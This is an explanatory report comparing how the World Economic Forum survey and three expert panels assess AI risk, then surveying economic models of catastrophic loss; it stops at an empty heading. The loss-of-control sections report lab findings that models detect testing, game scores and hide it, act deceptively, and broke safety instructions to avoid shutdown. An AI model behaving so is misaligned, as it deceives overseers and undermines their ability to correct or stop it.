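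One question in the 2026 survey does mention catastrophe. Respondents chose among five outlooks for the world, from "calm" to "stormy", which the Forum defined as global catastrophic risks looming. Eight percent chose "stormy" for the next two years, and 19% chose it for the next ten. The Forum asked the same question about technology, and 32% expected the next two years to be calm or stable, a relatively hopeful answer for this survey. But the options do not define a catastrophe or let respondents say which one they expect.

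### The chapter on AI

The report also contains long essays on six themes, including AI, that do more than explain the rankings. According to the World Economic Forum, 161 people contributed to the report through interviews and workshops between May and November 2025. The report's advisory board includes people from Oxfam, Duke University, the technology company Infosys and Zurich Insurance Group. The essays therefore draw partly on specialists and published research, and they cover dangers that were not in the survey.

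In its AI chapter, the World Economic Forum calls loss of control the "ultimate threat to societies" and describes two ways it could happen. In the first, AI agents, robots and automated infrastructure gradually take over jobs that people used to do, and each step moves a little influence over the economy, culture and government away from humans. This needs no sudden leap in AI ability. In the second, companies use AI agents to develop better AI agents, until the companies may no longer understand how their own systems work. This automation also speeds up progress, so regulators have less time to learn what they are regulating.

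The chapter also describes equally serious military scenarios, in which an automated early-warning system might mistake a missile test for an attack and set off a rival's automated defences, starting a war before any leader could intervene, or small groups might use AI to design biological weapons. The Forum argues that competition between major powers encourages them to deploy military AI quickly and test it less, which would make failures more likely where they would do the most harm.

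Survey respondents seem to have associated AI mainly with harms other than war and weapons of mass destruction. When the Forum asked which other risks adverse outcomes of AI would trigger, misinformation and cyber insecurity were among the strongest answers. The Forum's map of AI's connections to other risks also includes unemployment, inequality and online harms, but not armed conflict or biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. The Forum leaves out any link that fewer than a quarter of respondents identified, so most people who considered AI probably did not choose either conflict or these weapons.

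The chapter's recommendations address the respondents' worries more than its own worst scenarios. They begin with reskilling, support for people who have to change jobs, and better monitoring of the labour market, followed by public digital infrastructure, education and social protection. The Forum calls only at the end for co-ordination on minimum standards for safety, transparency and ethical deployment, particularly for military, biometric and large-scale decision-making systems. It adds that this would require co-operation similar to that on nuclear or biological weapons.

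Most of these proposals would do little about loss of control. Retraining, for example, may help an accountant who has lost their job, but it does not help a laboratory understand the system it has built. The final proposal could matter a lot, but the Forum does not say who would negotiate the standards, who would carry out inspections or what would happen to a country that refused. The comparison with nuclear and biological weapons is also vague, because only the nuclear system has inspectors.

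The report is more specific about quantum technology than about AI, even though respondents ranked frontier technologies last among risks over the next two years. Its quantum chapter advises organisations to start replacing encryption that a future quantum computer could break, and offers five principles for doing so. It also proposes that countries agree to ban the use of quantum computing for mass decryption, and says that a non-proliferation treaty with mutual verification may be needed. Encryption is probably easier to give advice about, because the threat is well defined and replacement standards exist. The AI chapter may start with training programmes because the Forum writes for companies and ministries, which know how to run them.

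### Infectious disease in the 2020 edition

The World Economic Forum published the 2020 edition of its Global Risks Report on 15 January of that year, eight weeks before the World Health Organization described COVID-19 as a pandemic. According to Adda247's *World Economic Forum releases the Global Risks Report 2020*, respondents completed the survey between 5 September and 22 October 2019, so they could not have known about the new virus. The survey is therefore a fair, though small, test of their foresight.

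The survey's roughly 800 respondents ranked infectious diseases 10th out of 30 risks by impact over the next ten years, behind cyberattacks and a breakdown of information infrastructure. Infectious diseases did not make the top ten by likelihood. The Forum also listed the ten short-term risks that the most respondents expected to increase during 2020. The list ran from economic confrontations, at 78.5%, to uncontrolled fires, at 70.7%, and included no diseases.

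The report's chapter on health systems would have given a health minister some reason to check the country's preparations, and much more than the rankings alone. It cited a new index of health security, according to which no country was prepared for an epidemic or pandemic. The executive summary warned that past successes against disease did not guarantee future results, but it put more emphasis on vaccine hesitancy, drug resistance and chronic illness than on a new virus.

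The 2020 result shows that a disaster can happen within months of a survey without having stood out in its rankings. One pandemic is not enough to judge how accurate the ratings generally are, because an event can happen even if people were right to call it unlikely. A proper test would compare many ratings over many years with what followed, and it would need actual probabilities, which were not collected in either the 2020 or the 2026 survey.

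In the 2021 edition, infectious diseases rose from tenth to first by impact, according to Down To Earth's *Infectious diseases bigger global threat than climate change*. They ranked fourth by likelihood, and about 58% of respondents called them a critical short-term threat, as the insurance trade press reported in *Contagious diseases, climate change 'key global risks'*. The survey had more than 650 respondents, according to Reuters' *Epidemics lead world's biggest short-term risks* (2021).

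By the 2026 edition, infectious diseases had fallen to 27th on the two-year list and 22nd on the ten-year list. The change in scales prevents an exact comparison, but method alone is unlikely to explain such a large drop. Another pandemic is still possible, so it seems more likely that respondents rate a danger highly while it is in the news and lower when it is not. If they treat AI the same way, it would probably rise on the two-year list after a serious accident, when the warning would be less useful.

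### Criticism and the Forum's stated purpose

The security analyst Natasha Fernando objected in The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing The 2021 Global Risks Report* that the report rests on opinions, which may be biased or poorly informed. She gave the example of an environmental activist who rates geopolitical risks low for lack of knowledge. She also criticised the sample, in which 73% of respondents were men, only 2.2% were under 30, and Europeans were heavily over-represented.

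The sample has since become more balanced in some ways. In the 2026 edition, men were 60% of respondents and people under 30 were 11%. Europe and Northern America still supplied 56% of respondents, compared with about 20% for eastern, south-eastern and southern Asia combined and under 6% for sub-Saharan Africa. The makeup of the sample can affect the results. Respondents under 30 ranked biological, chemical or nuclear weapons or hazards 10th among risks over the next ten years, compared with 20th in the full sample.

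Fernando's point about expertise is the more serious one for AI. A survey of leaders does not have to represent the world's population, but it should matter whether the people rating a technical danger understand it. The Forum asks respondents for their area of expertise, yet the report breaks its rankings down only by age and type of organisation. It would be useful to know whether AI researchers gave AI a higher score than bankers did, and the Forum may already have the data.

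In the preface to the 2026 edition, the Forum's managing director, Saadia Zahidi, writes that the report "does not offer predictions" and sets out a range of possible futures to help with prevention. That is reasonable for the scenarios in the essays. It is less so for the survey, because respondents say which risk is most likely to cause a global crisis in the coming year, and most people would call that a prediction.

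The report is also meant to influence what leaders discuss. In 2020 the Forum's president, Børge Brende, wrote that the organisation uses the conclusions to inform its initiatives throughout the year. Knowing what influential people fear is useful for that purpose, even if they are wrong. However, the Forum does not choose what to cover by ranking alone. The 2026 report gives AI and quantum technology a chapter each, although they ranked 30th and 33rd on the two-year list.

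## What expert panels have concluded

The World Economic Forum asks leaders from many fields to score 33 risks. Three international panels of specialists focus on AI: the OECD's Expert Group on AI Futures, the team behind the International AI Safety Report, and the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. All three rely mostly on other people's research, so their conclusions can't be much more certain than that research allows.

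### Who chose the experts

| | OECD expert group | International AI Safety Report | UN scientific panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Origin | The OECD set it up in 2023 | Governments at the 2023 Bletchley summit asked for it | The General Assembly created it in August 2025 |
| Experts | Three co-chairs, from a university, IBM and the German government, and a wider group | A chair, more than 30 writers, and advisers whom governments and international bodies nominated | 40 people from 37 countries, whom the Secretary-General proposed and the Assembly appointed |
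| Who settles the wording | The OECD, after showing experts the drafts | The chair and the writers | The members, by broad consensus |
| Main publication | Ten benefits, ten risks and ten policy priorities, November 2024 | Second annual review of the research, February 2026 | Preliminary report, July 2026 |
| Policy advice | Yes | No specific recommendations | "Policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive" |

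The OECD's *Expert Group on AI Futures Concept Note* (2023) says that policy discussions often dealt with existing problems, while the long-term implications of AI remained largely unknown. It started from future risks that included bias, surveillance, job losses and mass manipulation. The OECD's foresight unit was already looking at more extreme dangers. Notes on an earlier expert discussion (OECD, 2023) list the unit's project on "emerging global existential risks", a phrase that usually means threats to humanity's survival or long-term future.

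The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) has a narrower scope, covering only risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. It leaves out topics from the first edition such as copyright and privacy. Its chair is Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal. Governments could nominate advisers but not veto the text. Australia, for example, sent a research director from its national science agency (Australian Government, *International AI safety report 2026*, 2025). The 29 nominating countries include China but not the United States, although many of the writers and senior advisers work at American universities.

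The UN panel has the widest remit of the three, from farming to child safety, but the General Assembly barred it from considering military uses of AI. Its members serve three-year terms in a personal capacity, and no more than two come from any one country. Bengio co-chairs this panel too, with Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize.

Several other people have been involved in more than one panel. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, co-chaired the OECD group and advised on the Safety Report. Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf, who sit on the UN panel, also advised on the Safety Report. Mila, the Montreal institute that Bengio founded, helps run the Safety Report's secretariat, and Mila says that several members of its community contributed to the UN report. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel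 on AI* (2026) also cites the Safety Report repeatedly as evidence. Agreement among the panels is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among three groups working separately.

### How the OECD arrived at ten risks

In August 2023 the OECD began surveying its expert group about 131 possible benefits, risks and policy responses. According to its summary of a meeting held that September (OECD, 2024), members scored each item from 0 to 10 for importance, and again for what the OECD called actionability. They were to judge importance by weighing both the size and the probability of the possible effects. That is clearer than the Forum's question about "likely impact", but it still produces a single score, so an improbable catastrophe could get the same score as a likely nuisance.

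Actionability meant how much a group of like-minded countries could achieve if they had the political will. A danger that could be reduced only if every country with a large AI industry co-operated would score low, because like-minded countries could not reduce it alone. When OECD staff drew up an early set of desirable and undesirable futures, they used items from the top fifth for importance that were also in the top half for actionability. This could exclude a grave danger that had no obvious remedy. Members saw the problem and asked the OECD to make clear that a low score meant an item was difficult to act on, not that it was a low priority.

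According to a later OECD meeting summary (2024), the exercise ended with 21 benefits, 38 risks and 66 policy options, and the plan was to publish the ten most important of each. This kept nearly half of the benefits but only about a quarter of the risks, even though members had at first rated risks as somewhat more important than benefits. The equal length of the published lists is therefore not evidence that members found benefits and risks to be in balance.

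The OECD's *Assessing potential future artificial intelligence risks, benefits and policy imperatives* (2024) lists ten benefits of AI, including faster scientific progress and higher productivity. The risks it identifies include more sophisticated cyberattacks, manipulation and fraud that damage democracy, concentrated power, incidents in critical systems, and worse inequality and poverty. Its policy priorities include clearer rules on liability (who pays when AI causes harm), "red lines" that AI developers and users must not cross, investment in safety research, and adequate risk management.

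These headings are sensible, but they leave the hardest choices open. A government that accepts the case for red lines still has to decide where to draw them and how to tell when a company has crossed one. Some members had advised the OECD to keep the consensus general because the specifics tended to divide people.

### Loss of control

The OECD's summary of its 2024 report does not name loss of control among the priority risks. The closest entry in the full list is harm from AI systems whose objectives do not match people's preferences and values. Such a mismatch could lead to loss of control, but the entry also covers much milder failures. Investment in safety and some kinds of red lines would help with both.

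When the experts met in September 2023, the OECD found particular agreement on controlling dangerous models. The experts also seemed to agree that a full ban on advanced AI would do more harm than good, while more controlled release might help. They were divided over the comparison with nuclear weapons. One expert thought it misleading because harm from AI is invisible and embedded in society, and others replied that radiation is invisible too. They also disagreed about whether AI safety or the broader effects on society should come first.

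Bengio and colleagues devote a section to loss of control, which covers only cases where regaining control would be impossible or extremely costly. Such a loss would require three conditions. AI systems would need the ability to undermine human control, for example by hiding what they were doing and carrying out long plans. They would need a tendency to use that ability harmfully. And people would have to deploy them where they had enough access to do damage. A system that met the first two conditions might still be containable if it had no access to other computers.

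The evidence comes largely from laboratory tests. Some models can detect when they are being tested. Some exploit loopholes to get a high score without doing the task properly, and can learn to conceal that they plan to do so. This makes safety tests less reliable, because a model that behaves well during a test may behave differently afterwards. Bengio and colleagues concluded that systems showed early signs of the relevant abilities, but not at a level that would enable loss of control.

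Experts also disagree widely about how plausible such scenarios are. Some consider them implausible because they expect that AI will never become capable enough or that monitoring will catch the problem in time. Others think human extinction is a plausible result. Bengio and colleagues trace the dispute to different expectations about what AI will be able to do, how it will tend to behave and where people will deploy it, and they do not try to settle it with a numerical estimate.

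The United Nations panel is more alarmed. It finds that the risk of losing control grows significantly as people give AI systems more agency, and that current oversight cannot adequately manage that risk. Like the Safety Report, it cites deceptive behaviour and models that detect when they are being tested. It also refers to laboratory cases in which AI systems broke safety instructions to avoid being shut down. Like the World Economic Forum, it worries about companies using AI to develop better AI, and it notes that developers reportedly use AI to write 75% of their new code.

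News coverage made the panel's conclusion sound stronger than its text. Business Standard's *Unchecked AI may pose catastrophic risks, warns UN panel preliminary report*, a Reuters story, attributed to the panel a warning that there were no guarantees against catastrophic harm. The wording comes from Bengio, who said in a press release from the United Nations (2026) that science "currently cannot guarantee" that increasingly capable AI will not cause such harm, either on its own or through malicious users. In the report itself, the panel says there are no scientific guarantees that AI agents will not violate instructions. Such violations can be far less serious than a catastrophe, such as deleting a file the agent was told to leave alone.

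The UN panel separately warns that the gap between AI's capabilities and methods of managing risk may lead to catastrophic outcomes, so Bengio was not contradicting it. But little follows from the absence of a guarantee alone. Engineers cannot guarantee that a bridge will never collapse, but they can usually estimate how often bridges of that type fail. Neither the panel nor Bengio and colleagues offer a comparable estimate for advanced AI.

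The UN panel's mandate includes recording scientific disagreement. Its report does this well for the economy, giving forecasts that range from barely noticeable growth to a tenfold rise in output, but it records no similar disagreement about loss of control. Unlike the Safety Report, it does not mention that some experts find the whole scenario implausible.

### Help with biological weapons

The two more recent panels agree more closely about biological weapons. Both find that AI is making relevant expertise easier to obtain, and say that researchers don't know how much this raises the chance of an attack. The OECD does not mention the subject in the summary of its ten risks, although its staff included misuse by malicious actors among the undesirable futures they presented in 2023.

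The most concrete evidence in the Safety Report is that several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. Bengio and colleagues also cite controlled studies and newer tests suggesting that AI can give substantially more help with weapons development than the internet alone, though they say larger studies are needed to confirm this.

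Such studies are expensive, and there are legal and ethical limits on asking volunteers to make a pathogen. Researchers can test whether a model gives good instructions, but a person following them would still need materials and practical skill, so a good score might exaggerate the danger. Tests might also understate the danger, because they usually examine one tool and an attacker could combine several. Bengio and colleagues say it is unclear which error is larger. Some developers also withhold results that are too sensitive to publish, so outsiders cannot check them.

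The experts also have not settled whether AI would mainly help novices or people who already have expertise. Helping novices could create many more potential attackers, while helping people with expertise could make a small number of dangerous people faster, so the two possibilities call for different precautions.

The danger extends beyond chatbots to the specialised AI tools that scientists use to design proteins and study viruses. Of 375 such tools that researchers surveyed, only 3% had any safeguards, according to BISI's *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a briefing on the Safety Report. Many of these tools are useful for medicine, so governments would have to weigh that benefit against the danger before restricting them.

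The United Nations panel lists biological misuse as an evidence gap. It accepts that AI is lowering the expertise needed to develop and use engineered biological agents, but says that the extent of the risk, and the conditions under which it could lead to a deliberate pandemic, remain poorly understood. The panel considers only attackers outside governments because it is barred from covering military subjects. Its work would therefore exclude a secret state programme like the Soviet one, even if AI made such a programme more dangerous.

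Uncertainty about AI's contribution to biological risk need not delay every precaution. Bengio and colleagues describe, but do not recommend, several measures that would reduce that risk whether or not AI was involved, including screening orders for synthetic DNA, tracking outbreaks better and developing antivirals that work against many viruses.

### Where AI is heading

Since its 2024 list, the OECD has developed four scenarios for AI's abilities up to 2030, ranging from stagnation to faster improvement than before. The Safety Report uses these scenarios, and Bengio and colleagues treat the whole range as plausible. They explain that shortages of data or energy might slow or stop progress, while AI that helps with AI research might accelerate it dramatically. Governments can use such scenarios to check whether a policy would work in several different futures, but not to determine which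 future to expect.

The UN panel's figures, published five months later, look closer to the faster scenarios. On one index that combines about 40 tests, frontier models improved nearly twice as fast after April 2024 as before. The best score on FrontierMath, a difficult mathematics test, rose from 19% in January 2025 to 88% in 2026. The panel also cites research in which the length of software tasks leading systems could complete doubled every four to seven months.

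Expert reports on AI go out of date quickly. Bengio and colleagues used research published before December 2025, when AI agents could reliably complete some coding tasks that take a person about half an hour. Leading models now often complete software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. The finding that AI lacked the abilities needed for loss of control applies to systems about a year old and may be too reassuring about current ones.

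Both teams have tried to publish more often. According to Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio*, the Safety Report's team issued an update in October 2025, between its two full editions, and argued that the field was moving too fast for a single annual report. The UN panel plans short briefs on pressing subjects, including child safety, the environment and whether existing AI rules work. Its first comprehensive report is due in 2027, and the United Nations' *Preliminary Report* page says the next annual report will inform a meeting of governments in New York that May.

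### Consensus and politics

The UN panel's members affirm broad agreement with their report, but nobody has to endorse every point, and readers cannot tell who objected to what. The National's *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation* (2026) reports that Ressa told reporters the panel had been deliberately cautious and required a broad scientific consensus before it included a finding. This rule keeps out alarming claims with weak support, but it could also keep out a correct warning that only a few specialists yet accept, which could be the worse mistake when the risk is catastrophic.

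Panels can handle disagreement differently. Some of the OECD's experts suggested the Oxford Process, in which scholars debate a controversy until they agree on a fair description of what divides them. The OECD also had a simple statistical option, because it had calculated how much its experts' scores varied on each item. The Safety Report's pages on loss of control are probably the best example of describing disagreement openly. They set out what each side believes and why, and they were published without anyone having to give up a position.

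Politics also affects who gets a seat. The United States and China have two members each on the UN panel, although companies in those countries develop almost all of the leading general-purpose models. Spreading the other seats widely has benefits. For example, the panel reports that machine translation into Tigrinya, a language of Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, turned "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides". A panel drawn entirely from frontier laboratories might easily have missed that. But wide representation also leaves fewer places for specialists in testing the most powerful models, who matter most for judging loss of control.

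A panel may also have institutional interests. The UN panel describes a UN-based platform as a promising place for governments, scientists and AI developers to hold continuous talks. That may be right, but the UN created the panel, so one would expect it to favor a UN platform.

The main argument for these panels is that governments need to agree on the facts before they can negotiate. According to the United Nations panel, most countries, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess frontier models. Without a shared assessment, a small country's officials would have to rely on the companies selling the models or on a larger government with its own interests. Officials are also more likely to trust a report that experts from their own region helped write. These are good reasons for a common review of the evidence, even if the experts disagree about how likely a catastrophe is. Governments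 would still have to decide how much risk to accept.

Even with better-chosen members, the panels would still be short of data. Private companies produced 91% of notable AI models in 2025, and the UN panel says government experts mainly receive the test results that developers choose to share. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI were among the industry reviewers of the Safety Report. They could correct mistakes about their own systems, but reviewing a draft did not oblige them to reveal unpublished results.

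## Economic theory of rare and very large losses

Governments have to decide how much to spend on reducing the dangers that expert panels describe. Economists have tried to explain why companies and countries underspend on preventing catastrophes, and to calculate how much they should spend. The explanations are fairly solid, but the calculations are less reliable because they need probabilities that nobody can measure.

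### Why companies and countries underspend

An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people other than those who decide on an activity. A laboratory that skips a month of safety tests can sell its product a month sooner and keep the revenue. If the product then helps someone start a pandemic, most of the losses fall on people who never dealt with the laboratory. Its managers could die too, which gives them some reason to be careful, but their deaths would be a tiny part of the total loss.

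Countries face a similar problem, because a lower chance of a pandemic is a global public good: every country benefits whether or not it pays. Suppose a programme costs $10 billion a year and prevents $30 billion a year in expected losses, spread evenly over the world's population. A country with 5% of the world's people gets $1.5 billion of the benefit, so it would lose money by paying for the programme alone. If twenty such countries split the cost, each would pay $500 million for its $1.5 billion benefit, but each would gain even more if the other nineteen paid for everything.

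Competition can make developers less cautious even about disasters that would harm them. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, models a race between two developers of artificial general intelligence (AI that can do all the intellectual work that people do). In a simplified version, each laboratory expects its rival to launch if it holds back. Any launch has a 90% chance of winning the launching laboratory a prize V and a 10% chance of causing a disaster, with a loss of D for each laboratory. A laboratory that launches has an expected payoff of 0.9V − 0.1D. One that waits gets no prize but still faces the risk from its rival's launch, so its expected payoff is −0.1D. Launching is therefore better by 0.9V, however large D is.

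If V is $100 billion and D is $2 trillion, launching has an expected value of minus $110 billion, but the laboratory launches anyway because waiting has an expected value of minus $200 billion. Tan calls the set of such cases the "suicide region". It grows with D, because a bigger disaster makes more launches harmful without making waiting more attractive.

This result depends heavily on the assumption that the rival will launch regardless and with the same risk. If one laboratory's restraint would persuade the other to wait, or give both time to make their systems safer, D matters again. Tan contrasts the result with a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which developers choose whether to co-operate before the race starts. In that model, mutual restraint is stable if the loss from a disaster exceeds the advantage of coming first. Tan also assumes that second place is worth almost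 nothing, which may be wrong.

Tan proposes that developers could agree to share the winner's prize, which would make coming first less important, or that the law could make whoever launches liable for the damage. In the two-player model, liability eliminates the suicide region only when it reaches 2D, the two players' combined loss.

### Liability that stops at a company's assets

No company could pay for a global catastrophe, which limits what liability can do. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, showed that someone with $30,000 treats a possible $100,000 judgment the same as a possible $30,000 one. The same applies to an electricity company with $100 million in assets that is considering a nuclear plant, where an accident could cost billions.

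In Shavell's model, a company chooses how much to spend on care, x, and more care lowers the probability of an accident, p(x). If an accident causes losses of L, the best level of care for society minimises x + p(x)L. A risk-neutral company with assets of y, less than L, minimises x + p(x)y instead, so it takes too little care. Suppose an accident at a company's plant would cost $5 billion, and a $2 million safety system would lower its probability by 1 in 1,000. The system prevents $5 million in expected losses, so the company ought to buy it. But the company has only $100 million to lose, so its own expected saving is $100,000, which is less than the price of the system.

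The problem is less severe under a negligence rule, where a company pays only if it took less than proper care. Taking proper care then removes the liability, which is a bigger reward than slightly lowering the chance of having to pay. But a court would struggle to determine what proper care is for an AI system whose developers disagree about how to test it.

Insurance could help by making companies pay for expected losses in advance. But poorer companies have little reason to buy it, since much of the premium (seven-tenths in the $100,000 case) covers losses they would never pay. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, considered making insurance or a minimum level of assets a condition of entry. Either requirement can improve incentives, but it can also shut out useful companies with few assets. Compulsory insurance can even reduce care if insurers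 can't see how careful their customers are. Nuclear power has special liability rules, including compulsory cover, but an AI insurer would have less experience on which to base a premium.

Tan argues that liability would deter developers even if nobody could enforce it after an existential disaster. Shavell's result suggests that the deterrent would be much weaker than 2D.

### A cost-benefit calculation

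Governments often use cost-benefit analysis to decide whether a safety rule is worth having. They price lower death rates using the value of a statistical life, which is based on what people will pay for small reductions in risk. If 100,000 people would each pay $71 to lower their chance of dying by 1 in 100,000, together they would pay $7.1 million to prevent one expected death.

A rule that costs $10 billion a year might lower the yearly chance of an event that kills 100 million people by 1 in 100,000. It would then save 1,000 expected lives a year. At $3 million each, the benefit would be $3 billion, so the rule would fail a cost-benefit test. If the rule lowered the chance by 1 in 10,000 instead, it would save 10,000 expected lives a year, the benefit would be $30 billion, and it would pass easily.

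A value of $3 million is low by current standards for rich countries. The OECD recommended the same base value for its members in 2012, but that was in 2005 dollars and would be $4.6 million after adjustment to 2022. The OECD's *Recommended VSL estimates for policy analysis*, part of a 2025 report, gives $7.1 million for member countries, $8.5 million for the United States and $2.7 million for the world.

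| Value per life | Yearly benefit at 1 in 100,000 | Yearly benefit at 1 in 10,000 | Reduction at which the rule breaks even |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2.7 million (world) | $2.7 billion | $27 billion | 1 in 27,000 |
| $3 million (example) | $3 billion | $30 billion | 1 in 30,000 |
| $7.1 million (OECD) | $7.1 billion | $71 billion | 1 in 71,000 |
| $8.5 million (United States) | $8.5 billion | $85 billion | 1 in 85,000 |

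The rule fails at the smaller risk reduction and passes at the larger one whichever of these values the analyst picks, so the result depends more on the size of the reduction than on the value chosen. A ministry can estimate the effect of a road safety rule from thousands of past crashes, but nobody has comparable data on engineered pandemics or loss of control of AI. Even an accurate estimate of the total risk would not be enough, because the calculation requires the amount by which this rule reduces that risk.

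The last column is probably the most useful, since officials can ask whether a reduction of that size is plausible, and identify what they disagree about, without producing an exact probability.

### Discounting the future

Economists usually give less weight to costs and benefits that come later. At a discount rate r, a loss of L in t years has a present value of L/(1 + r)^t. A $1 billion loss in 100 years is worth about $370 million today at 1% a year and less than $8 million at 5%. A modest change in the rate can therefore determine whether preventing a distant disaster looks worthwhile.

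The OECD recommends raising the value per life in line with expected income growth before discounting it. With 2% annual income growth and a 4% discount rate, preventing a death in 50 years counts for about 38% as much as preventing one now. Without the income adjustment, it would count for about 14%.

The risk of extinction is itself a reason to discount future benefits, since there may be nobody alive to enjoy them. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Paradox of Doom*, compare this risk with the ordinary risk of death. People who care about their descendants can partly make up for their own mortality by having children, but children don't help if everyone dies. In a family line of constant size, with no other reason to discount, the discount rate equals the yearly risk of extinction. If that risk is 1%, a benefit 50 years away keeps about 60% of its value. Growiec and Prettner conclude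 that a greater threat of extinction makes people less patient, and so less willing to invest in preventing it.

That makes sense for a risk that people take as given, but it is less convincing for one they could reduce, because the greater the danger, the more there is to gain by removing it.

### When expected loss has no limit

Discounting shrinks distant losses, but the worst outcomes could still be large enough to dominate the calculation. Expected loss depends on how fast probabilities fall as damage rises. In one example, a $1 trillion loss has a 10% probability, and each loss ten times larger is a hundred times less likely. The $1 trillion loss then adds $100 billion to the expected loss, the $10 trillion loss adds $10 billion, and the remaining terms soon become negligible. If each loss ten times larger is only five times less likely, the terms are $100 billion, $200 billion, $400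 billion and so on, and their sum grows without limit. Statisticians call this second distribution fat-tailed.

Weitzman (2009) argued in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* that uncertainty about a catastrophe can itself produce a fat tail. The argument uses a standard utility function, C^(1−η)/(1−η), where C is consumption and η measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. If η is above 1, utility falls without limit as consumption approaches zero.

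Let Y be the growth of the logarithm of consumption, and let η measure society's aversion to risk. The value today of a guaranteed extra dollar in the future is proportional to the expected value of e^(−ηY). If Y follows a normal distribution with a known mean μ and variance σ², this expected value is e^(−ημ + η²σ²/2), which is finite. But if people have to estimate the variance from limited data, their forecast of Y typically follows a Student's t-distribution, which has fatter tails. The expected value is then infinite, so in theory society would give up almost everything now to have a little more in the worst future. Economists call this result the Dismal Theorem.

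An analyst can get a finite answer by assuming a maximum possible loss, but the answer then depends on that maximum, which can't be estimated from data on ordinary losses. In the fat-tailed example, raising the maximum from $100 trillion to $1,000 trillion raises the expected loss from $700 billion to $1.5 trillion.

In reply, Nordhaus (2009), in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem*, accepted that the choice of probability distribution matters, but argued that the theorem's conditions, which concern the shape of the uncertainty and people's aversion to risk, are limited and don't hold in many uncertain situations. The assumption about utility looks especially doubtful for extinction. People accept small risks of death to drive to work, so they evidently don't treat their own deaths as infinitely bad. If extinction is a finite loss, however large, the expected loss from a small chance of it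 is also finite.

According to *Once In A Centillion Years* in the Chicago Policy Review, Nordhaus also concluded in a later paper that the right response depends partly on whether society can apply new knowledge in time. That is easier with a danger that builds up over decades than with a virus that spreads in weeks.

*Testing the dismal theorem* applied a statistical test to estimates of climate damage from three widely used economic models. It reports that two models didn't support the theorem, while the third did at low discount rates with most estimation methods. Published estimates as a whole gave it qualified support. These results are evidence about the models, because there have been too few climate catastrophes to test the tail of the damage distribution directly. Weitzman (2011) was in any case more committed to the simple ideas behind the approach than to the technicalities. In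 practice, a central estimate can miss most of the expected loss.

### Several catastrophes at once

Governments also face more than one possible catastrophe. Martin and Pindyck (2015) showed in *Averting Catastrophes* that preventing all of them can be a mistake even if preventing any one of them alone would be worth the cost.

In one of their examples, two disasters are certain to happen at a future date, and each will halve consumption. People would give up as much as 40% of their consumption, now and at that date, to prevent either one alone. Preventing each disaster costs 35%, so each project passes an ordinary cost-benefit test on its own. With η at 2 and no discounting, welfare is −5 if people prevent neither disaster, −4.62 if they prevent one, and −4.73 if they prevent both. Preventing only one is best because paying for it leaves people poorer, and giving up 35% of what remains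 would hurt them more than preventing the second disaster would help.

Their general model assumes that disasters arrive at random, independently of one another and at known average rates. Each destroys a random share of consumption, and the same kind can strike again. If w is the largest share of consumption that people would give up to prevent a disaster, and τ is the share that prevention costs, then

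B = (1 − w)^(1−η) − 1 and K = (1 − τ)^(1−η) − 1

measure the benefit and cost in terms of utility. The best set of projects maximises (1 + the sum of the Bs) divided by the product of the (1 + K)s. Benefits add up while costs multiply. If a government is already going to prevent disaster 1, it should prevent disaster 2 only if B₂/K₂ is greater than 1 + B₁.

Small projects can cause the same problem if there are enough of them. If people would pay 2% of consumption to prevent each of many disasters, and preventing each one costs 1.5%, the best number to prevent is 17 when η is 2. But a single $10 billion rule costs about 0.01% of world output, so the ordinary test works well enough for it. Spending on catastrophic risks would have to grow a great deal before Martin and Pindyck's result became a good reason to refuse more.

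Martin and Pindyck also found that other dangers raise the amount people should pay to prevent any one disaster, provided that η is above 1. This seems to contradict Growiec and Prettner. The results differ because Martin and Pindyck's disasters leave survivors who are poorer and need their remaining income more, while extinction leaves nobody to benefit.

### Trading AI growth against extinction

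*The A.I. Dilemma*, by the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2023), examines a technology that could make people much richer or kill them all. Jones starts with an AI that raises consumption by g each year but has a yearly probability δ of causing extinction. It is worth continuing to run the AI as long as δv(c) ≤ g, where v(c) is the value of a year of life divided by a year's consumption. Jones puts v at about 6 for the United States today. This value rises as people get richer, because they have more to lose by dying and less to gain from extra consumption.

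With g at 10% and δ at 1%, people should use the AI until v reaches 10. If η is 1, v rises very slowly, so they should continue for 40 years. Consumption would rise 55-fold, and the chance of extinction over that period would be about one in three. If η is 2, they should stop after 4.5 years, with consumption 57% higher and a 4% chance of extinction. But if δ is 2%, they shouldn't start at all, whether η is 1, 2 or 3. Jones calls the values for δ "completely made up", yet the choice between them can determine whether people should use the AI at all.

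In a second model, people face a single extinction risk when they adopt the AI. Without it, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year. The table shows the largest extinction risk worth accepting.

| η | 10% growth, death rate unchanged | Unlimited consumption at once, death rate unchanged | 10% growth, death rate halved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
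| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

Even unlimited consumption justifies little risk when η is 2 or 3, because utility has an upper limit. Halving the death rate justifies much more, since it would double life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. Caring more about the future can then raise the acceptable risk further. When Jones lowered the discount rate in the version with unlimited consumption and halved death rates, the acceptable risk at an η of 2 rose from about 30% to 91%.

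That result seems a good reason to distrust the model's treatment of extinction. Jones treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as equal to the certain death of 10% of the population, and acknowledges that many people see these as different. The calculation also leaves out the option of waiting until AI is safer. *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’: An Extension for EAs and a Summary for Non-economists*, a forum post, adds this option to the model and finds that allowing for economic growth without advanced AI weakens the case for accepting high risks.

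### How much to spend on AI safety

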